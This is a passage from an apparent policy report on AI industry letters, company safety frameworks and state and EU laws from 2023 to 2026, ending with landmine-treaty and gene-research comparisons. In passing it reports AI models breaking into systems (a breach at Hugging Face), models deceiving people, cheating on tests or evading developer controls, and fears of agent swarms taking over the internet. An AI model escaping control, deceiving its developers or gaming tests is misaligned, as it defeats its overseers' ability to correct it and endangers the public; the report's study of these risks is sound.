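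Soares also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz found that too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside". They disagreed more seriously about the passage on using extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares thinks neither will be much use once AI systems are improving themselves, and that naming them makes the problem look solvable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz answered that they are necessary even if not sufficient, and that people who agree on the necessary part can argue about the rest later.

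Soares proposed replacement wording, in which society "may need the option to stop" before automated research runs out of control. He argued that the drafters could use a strong verb because the sentence already contained "may". Mowshowitz agreed that they should have been able to write this, but he expected that "stop" would have lost them many signatures, and he supported the published version. Soares also praised the statement's admission that AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's control, and said he was glad the statement existed.

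Neither of them can show how many signatories a bolder letter would have lost. The best clue is that the two earlier texts, which used stronger verbs, attracted hardly anyone senior at a frontier developer. But the pause letter came out when models were far weaker, so some people who refused to sign it in 2023 might have signed the same words in 2026.

### How many staff signed, and what they could threaten

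The share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because an early copy of the signatures groups all Google signatories together and includes at least one person from Google's cloud business. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only company conspicuously missing.

An earlier petition drew a much larger share of staff. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees told the board they might leave for Microsoft unless it brought Altman back, and within days it did. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post compared the two, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, whereas the 2026 letter was trying to change US policy. Unlike the 2023 signers, the 2026 signers did not say what they would do if refused, and with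 a tenth of the staff or fewer at each company, they could not have carried out much of a threat.

The letter could still help a manager who wanted to slow down. An executive who proposes delaying a model has to worry about losing employees to a faster rival, and that is less likely if many people at every rival have signed. Mowshowitz took hope from the letter partly because of what it did and partly because it showed how much support already existed.

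### A letter for open weights in the same week

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and its allies published their letter in favour of open-weight models. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since thieves can steal them and outsiders cannot see how they fail, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Willison was surprised that the letter also defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

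The two letters are in tension. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so it cannot slow anyone who has downloaded them, and distillation helps followers catch up while the leaders hold back. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* remarked that the request came days after the same labs had championed openness. OpenAI signed one letter as a company, though late, and endorsed the other. It could do both because neither letter required it to publish or delay a model.

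### Amodei's September essay

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI was advancing so fast that it called for "extreme caution", and that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported this four days before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. When Altman endorsed that essay, he added that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". So the essay probably did not persuade OpenAI to support pacing, although it may have made it easier for OpenAI to express that support publicly.

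Amodei gave two reasons for his own change of mind. The first was that AI progress had been speeding up since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear, after the breach at Hugging Face, that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He did not credit the people who had wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that their idea "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026, he thought an extra year or two would be worth having because researchers had something to study.

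Amodei's plan included Anthropic's promise, made on its own, to give outside evaluators access. It also asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

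Hassabis endorsed the essay but said the details "need working through". Musk, who also supported it, had signed the best known of the earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown in 2023, though Berkowitz treated his support for the essay as the surprise, saying he had pointedly stayed out of those calls. By the time he backed the essay, Musk also had a commercial tie to Amodei, since Anthropic was a big customer for his data centres.

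Like David Sacks, with his dare to the labs, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya opposed the call for a slowdown. He accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry policing itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic might gain from a slower race because it was ahead, whereas Musk, who faced a similar suspicion in 2023, would have gained from a pause because he was behind.

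### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government powers over the pace of the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought states should remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying that law should not protect a company from being sued. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points, which would leave Anthropic itself more exposed.

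The speed limit would bar developers from using a much stronger model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic announced that it would try a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could lengthen over time.

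Hours later, OpenAI published two safety principles of its own for the whole industry. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described the public response. Its title quotes a user who hoped Google would crush both companies. Another user wrote that neither company wanted to compete with Google, open source or China until it had become a federally protected monopoly.

The people who fear AI most were not satisfied either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström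 (2026) compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would run through six more generations of models once it takes off. Waiting fourteen days for each would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the law Amodei proposes. Anthropic could also keep using its previous model for the same research during those 84 days. Amodei argues in defence that even two weeks would break the tightest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

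### Whether any company slowed because of these texts

No one has identified a training run that the pause letter or the superintelligence statement stopped. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed break-ins by their own models, and some of the pauses began before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest candidate for a case in which a public statement changed what a developer did. The November essay only announced the delay. The September essay may have contributed to it, because Anthropic's chief executive had said that everyone must slow down and Sacks had dared him to go first, so he would have looked foolish if his next model had started on schedule. But Anthropic had already interrupted training several times that year without any public promise to do so, and it gave safety standards as the reason this time as well. A six-week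 delay would normally count as costly, but investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

Amodei says one company's restraint spreads to others through hiring. He tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to explain that to the companies they turned down. After a few of them have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in it. This requires a practice specific enough for a recruit to name. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but notes that candidates know what Anthropic wants to hear, so they may cite the practice to fit in, and rivals will then overestimate how much it matters. He also thinks that Anthropic, by leading the field, pushes other companies to race faster as well as to improve safety.

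### Did the pause letter make the later texts easier to sign?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates the radical flank effect. It can be positive, if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if they discredit everyone who seems to be on their side. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, but if its flank effect was positive, it might still have helped by making *Pacing the Frontier* look sensible.

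Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderates the same and separately varied how radical the other group's tactics and agenda were.

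Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates then seemed less radical and people identified with them more. A radical agenda did not produce this effect.

These results make it harder to credit the pause letter, because the letter combined a radical agenda with about the mildest tactic there is. If the results carry over to AI, the activists who blocked the doors of OpenAI's office did more for the moderates than the pause letter's signers. But they may not carry over, because the participants were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, whereas the people deciding whether to sign *Pacing the Frontier* were engineers who knew the arguments and whose pay depended on AI.

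Some of those engineers did make the comparison. An OpenAI employee who signs as viemccoy called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its sort that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". viemccoy had presumably looked at the earlier letters and rejected them, and a request to prepare looks modest next to a request to stop. But the remark also suggests that the earlier letters did some harm by making a call to slow AI sound like a call to end it. The drafters had to choose their words to avoid that association, and they did not entirely succeed. Many opponents, as Mowshowitz complained, ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down.

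Factors other than a flank effect could also explain the 2026 signatures. The models had become much more capable, OpenAI had disclosed the breach at Hugging Face only a week before, and Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause in June. A few signers had already been willing to sign a stronger text. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed both the pause letter and *Pacing the Frontier*.

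An extreme demand can also help moderates by frightening the people they are bargaining with, an effect the experiments did not test. When the chief executives supported Amodei in September, members of Congress were under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If the executives had the same concern, the old demand for a pause did eventually influence them, through a senator who had taken it up.

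## What governments took from each kind of text

Other politicians had used texts written by the AI industry or its critics before Bernie Sanders did. Since 2023, officials in Brussels, London, Washington and several American states have quoted such texts in speeches, cited them in official documents as reasons for decisions, and copied their content into rules.

Quoting a text is weak evidence that it influenced policy, because politicians often decide what to propose and then look for quotations that will impress the audience. A government's reliance on a text is stronger evidence, particularly when it gives the text as its reason for abandoning an earlier position. Copying is the best evidence that a text shaped a rule. Governments often copy without acknowledgement, but two similar texts may also have drawn on the same source.

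Counting citations treats all three alike and favours short texts that are easy to quote. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of official uses of the extinction statement, and the total would be hard to interpret. California's SB 53, the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, mentions neither the extinction statement nor any particular company's safety framework, so a count would give both zero. But the law's main clause follows the frameworks almost topic by topic.

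### Who quoted the extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole one-sentence statement in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023). She then listed what Europe was doing or should do about AI. The first item was the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. Another was to let start-ups train models on Europe's supercomputers, which has no obvious role in preventing extinction.

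Von der Leyen's proposal for a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, fits the consensus statement better. But she had already called for a new global framework three days earlier, in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), where she remarked that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation. She may have taken that argument from the consensus statement or from Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May.

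In the September speech, von der Leyen quoted the consensus statement, but she also mentioned the more specific promises that seven companies had made to the White House that July, and her own proposal imitated those. She wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the AI Act's principles before the law took effect. The Commission launched a scheme of that kind, the AI Pact, a year later.

The statement may have had more influence in Britain. In March 2023 the government called it "premature" to regulate large language models, but its priorities then changed quickly, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. In May, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed the risk of extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. When the statement came out at the end of the month, Sunak shared it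 online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In June he announced the summit, which took place that November at Bletchley Park.

Sunak also redirected a £100 million taskforce towards safety. It became the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, in some cases before their release. This is the best example of a government moving money and staff soon after the statement, and it led developers to start giving the institute access to their models. But the three executives had delivered the same warning in person, along with a specific proposal, and a House of Lords committee had suggested a London summit on AI in 2018. The statement probably made Sunak's decision easier to defend in public, but it is much less clear that he would have decided differently without it.

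The pause letter had some influence on the same events. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak chose to lead the taskforce, had signed it, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in Parliament to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe.

Neither text led to a binding British rule. In a speech at the Royal Society in October 2023, Sunak quoted the extinction sentence and said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The next day his government published a list of safety practices for frontier developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", an idea Anthropic had turned into company policy five weeks earlier. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, found that it had not introduced them.

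In the United States, Congress heard the warning before the statement existed. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence to him. Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who all signed the statement, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, but senators had good reason to invite them even if they had not signed. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, but it did not mention extinction.

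The statement has served as background for later bills. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted part of it in an analysis of SB 53, in a passage on loss of control that followed several examples of models deceiving people or cheating in tests. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and none of the bill's requirements depended on the quotation.

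### How company frameworks became law

The contents of SB 53 have a much clearer origin. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It said it was legislating because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore relied on both the companies' promises and their uneven record of keeping them.

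SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses similar topics in its safety and security chapter.

| In company frameworks | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe the thresholds and how the company tests for them | Define risk tiers and say what level of risk is acceptable |
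| Safeguards linked to thresholds | Describe how the company applies them | Apply safeguards strong enough to keep risk acceptable |
| Protection of model weights | Describe the security practices | Meet a stated security goal |
| Outside testing | Describe how the company uses outsiders | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Staff responsible for the policy | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibility at each level of the company |
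| Anonymous channel for staff concerns | Required, with monthly updates to the person who reported | Tell staff about protections for whistleblowers |
| Record of changes to the policy | Publish major changes and the reasons within 30 days | Keep the framework current and send updates to the regulator |
| Stopping when safeguards fall short | Nothing | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |

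California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do, so a developer with low standards can comply by describing them accurately. But it also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though that maximum penalty is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

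The last row of the table covers the promise to pause, which had divided the industry most. SB 53 does not require anyone to pause, and a company can remove a pause promise from its framework if it publishes a justification. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Williams and Freund note that by then it also had a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. A company with two such documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the law makes it follow. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

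Companies have also taken ideas from the law. SB 53 makes large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic first promised public Risk Reports five months after the law passed, and Williams and Freund found that the reports' contents broadly matched what California and the EU expect.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrower than they sound. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Another category requires harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face does not seem to fit any of these. It could fall under the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around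 its controls, but only if the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the test was not designed to bring it out.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter text, the first version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate shows that it required developers to have a written safety protocol in place before releasing a model. It also barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

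The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed the original text and replaced much of it with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept several of their own provisions. The final New York State Senate text requires a framework that "describes in detail how" a company handles each topic, while California requires one that "describes how" the company approaches it. New York also let its financial regulator write further rules. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

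Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which, like New York's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires an independent audit of each large developer every year from 2028, restoring a requirement that California had dropped. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company that promises little will have an easier audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will sell the same models everywhere.

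All three states copied practices that several rival companies had already adopted. By the time California passed its law, most of the leading developers had a safety framework, so publishing one was no longer a divisive commitment. The promise to pause never gained as much support. Legislators tried to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models in the first RAISE Act and an earlier California bill, but governors stopped them both times.

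On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of the state laws went back to asking companies for a promise. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on every frontier developer to negotiate a shared, externally verifiable plan for pacing development. They did not want this to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and their own laws gave them no way to slow it.

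### Who refused the EU code

The EU code came closest to making companies stop. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, but unlike in California, they have to justify them to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. Bengio, who had signed both the extinction statement and the pause letter, chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter. He is another signer who influenced a rule in person, though his scientific reputation would probably have earned him the job without either signature.

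OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signers.

Refusing to sign the code made a limited legal difference, because the code is only one way of complying with the AI Act. Signers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the code. Meta must meet the same requirements but show its compliance another way, and xAI must do so for the two chapters it rejected. The Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine any of them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

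For a company with $100 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty is $3 billion, three thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. This is a reason to take the EU code more seriously than the state laws, even though both draw on much the same company frameworks. Meta's refusal to sign the code may have lost Meta some goodwill with the regulator, but the company is still bound by the code's substance, as it would not have been if it had refused to sign the White House commitments in 2023.

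### Whether companies back weak rules to avoid strict ones

Critics suspect that AI companies endorse modest rules to head off demanding ones. California's legislature provided a fair test of this by considering a strict bill in 2024 and a mild one in 2025, both by Senator Scott Wiener.

The strict one was SB 1047. It would have required developers to have safeguards, including the ability to shut the whole system down, before training a model that cost more than $100 million. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and set up a state board to oversee the rules. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

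OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying regulation should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for substantial changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, even though it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

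Signing the extinction statement did not predict a company's position on SB 1047. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, and their companies fought the bill, while Musk, who had not signed, backed it. The opposition of OpenAI and Google fits the explanation that they disliked costly rules for themselves. It does not fit the theory that they wanted regulation to hurt small competitors, because the bill would have applied mainly to the richest developers. A person can also fear extinction and still think a particular bill is badly written.

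SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it. In its letter to the legislature, the company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said that it would formalise what Anthropic and many others already did. By that account, the law would change almost nothing Anthropic did. But the company also argued that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A law that only requires companies to continue their current practices is still useful if they would otherwise have abandoned them.

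The rest of the industry tried to weaken SB 53 further. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government. Trade groups complained about the fines, the deadlines and the exemption for smaller developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that, to address opponents' concerns, the sponsors dropped the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential.

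So the industry did push for shallower rules and got them, but the critics' theory has more trouble explaining what happened next. Newsom had presented SB 53, the milder law, as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and within a year Illinois had added the audits that California dropped. OpenAI still endorsed the emerging framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become the national standard. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had also urged legislators towards such a standard. Developers may consider a yearly audit worth accepting if it helps them avoid fifty different laws.

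### Federal proposals in 2026

By July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers had published plans for federal or international oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared each plan to an existing institution. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the start. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. All three plans went well beyond SB 53 on paper. They also suited companies that already had the lawyers and security staff to get through certification.

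Anthropic's lobbying that autumn was more cautious than its chief executive's plan. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

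This is the best evidence for the critics' theory, since it shows a company asking for less in private than it had in public. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as believing that Congress would never pass anything stronger, but a developer in that position can still publish the stronger version and let legislators cut it. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei set out principles for a law that would leave states largely free to go further, probably partly because of the leak and the criticism.

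The most divisive demand has also reached Congress. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with warning signs listed in the bill, pause advanced development and create a new federal department. It is much closer to the 2025 superintelligence statement than to any company's policy. It has not become law, and no frontier developer has offered to follow its terms. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

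### Promises and consumer protection law

A government can sometimes enforce a company's promise without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies for deceptive practices, which it defines as claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies, which companies are mostly free to write but must then follow. Facebook settled a case about broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

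The same reasoning could apply to safety claims. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release but did not, the FTC could argue that it had deceived them. A regulator could not use the extinction statement this way, because it makes no claim about any product.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

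Several of the promises that mattered most would be hard to enforce this way. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to researchers working on superintelligence, but few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause before any model triggered it, and a company can generally change its future conduct if it says so. A promise is also deceptive only if the company made it with no real intention of keeping it or reasonable basis for doing so. Even when the FTC wins, a company's first offence often leads to an order to change its conduct, with large fines reserved for companies that break the order.

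Enforcement can also discourage companies from making the promises it depends on. Under SB 53, the Illinois audit rules and the FTC's subpoenas, a company faces more legal risk the more precisely it has described its own safeguards. A lawyer would naturally advise it to promise less, or to replace stated duties with goals. Minimum standards would remove that incentive, because a company could not reduce its legal risk by promising less. The EU code goes some way towards setting such standards, but none of the three state laws does.

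## Evidence from weapons bans, gene research, treaties and corporate pledges

The first safety framework at a frontier developer dates from September 2023, and its most famous promise lasted less than two and a half years. That is a short record for judging the effects of such documents. Governments, scientists and manufacturers have made comparable promises for decades, and researchers have had time to study the results.

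### How a norm takes hold

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the best-known account of how a new standard of conduct spreads, which divides the life of an international norm into three stages.

1. In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign for the new standard, try to persuade a critical mass of states. They give the problem a name, dramatise it, and usually work from an organisation that gets them access to officials and the press. Some break the existing rules on purpose, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences.
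2. In the cascade, other states follow quickly, often without any pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate and be well thought of. Campaigners now monitor and shame more than they persuade. The Red Cross, for example, helped armies teach the first Geneva Convention to their soldiers and publicised violations.
3. By the time of internalisation, hardly anyone argues about the norm. Campaigners have little left to do, because professional training, law and office routine keep it going.

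Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual tipping point at about a third of all countries, as long as they include some "critical" ones, without which the norm can't achieve its purpose.

They admitted that they had no theory of why norms tip or when to expect it. They also worked mostly from norms that had succeeded, so it is hard to know how many norms reach a third of states and then stall. They deliberately measured norms by what governments say rather than what governments do. For example, when the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, they counted the explanation as a sign that it recognised the norm against landmines. By that measure, a cascade of signatures could happen without any government changing its conduct.

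### The landmine treaty

In the mid-1990s, United Nations talks on landmines produced only modest limits because every state had to agree to them. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the talks in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. The treaty did not let members opt out of any clause. It required them never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their land within ten.

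About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, backed the landmine ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which both made mines, joined them in the middle of that year. In December 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. American negotiators had asked for an exception for Korea, and the other countries refused. Petrova, who studied this treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, argues that a norm can spread quickly partly because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and leading states actively promote it. The great powers' absence made it easier to keep the text strict.

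The treaty coincided with a large change in its members' conduct. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey. Some of those armies would probably have scrapped old mines anyway, but that is a less likely explanation for Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, held more than a million mines when it joined in 2012, and had destroyed most of them by 2015.

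Countries outside the treaty changed their behavior too. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped. Landmine Monitor still listed twelve non-members as producers in 2025, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed the treaty's first 25 years and found that exports had almost ended.

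The treaty cannot have started American restraint on anti-personnel mines, although that restraint looks like the best evidence of influence on a non-member. The United States has not used these mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002, and it stopped exporting them in 1992. Both changes came about five years before the treaty. The campaign for a ban may have influenced both American policy and the treaty.

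That restraint did not become a habit either. President Obama limited the use of land mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022. The United States was then thought to have about three million mines in stock, The Washington Times (2022) reported. In November 2024 Biden gave some to Ukraine. A year later Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would allow their use anywhere, according to Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Each president could reverse the previous one's policy without anyone's permission, much as Google could delete its weapons principle.

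Members have also started to leave the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left by 20 February 2026, the first withdrawals ever to take effect. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members (MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)). The treaty's terms don't let Ukraine withdraw while it is at war, so it has announced that it is "suspending" the treaty, which the terms don't allow either.

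The five governments said they were withdrawing because of the threat from Russia. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) records that Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving, because their commander thought modern weapons could work better. Fourteen months later, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report by Sweden's defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to what it learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine, along with political shifts in Finland and the United States. So for the states most exposed to Russia, the ban had never become the unquestioned habit that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

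Finland has left the mine ban treaty but has not yet replaced the mines it destroyed. It gave notice on 10 July 2025 and had to wait six months. It wants a million new mines for about €100 million, but it had signed no contracts by October 2026, does not expect production until 2028 and will be taking deliveries into the 2030s (Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026)). Because the army destroyed its stock, the treaty still limits what it can do years after Finland stopped agreeing with it, whereas a promise that only restrains future behaviour has no comparable effect once it is abandoned.

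The great powers' refusal to join limited what the ban could do for people outside its membership. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Just over half were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Still, Croatia's farmers are safer now that deminers have cleared the country's minefields, whatever Myanmar's army does. A narrow coalition could achieve a good deal because most of the benefit of clearing a minefield goes to the people who live next to it.

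### The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he dropped the experiment. Others soon made gene splicing much easier, and laboratories that might be less cautious began requesting the materials.

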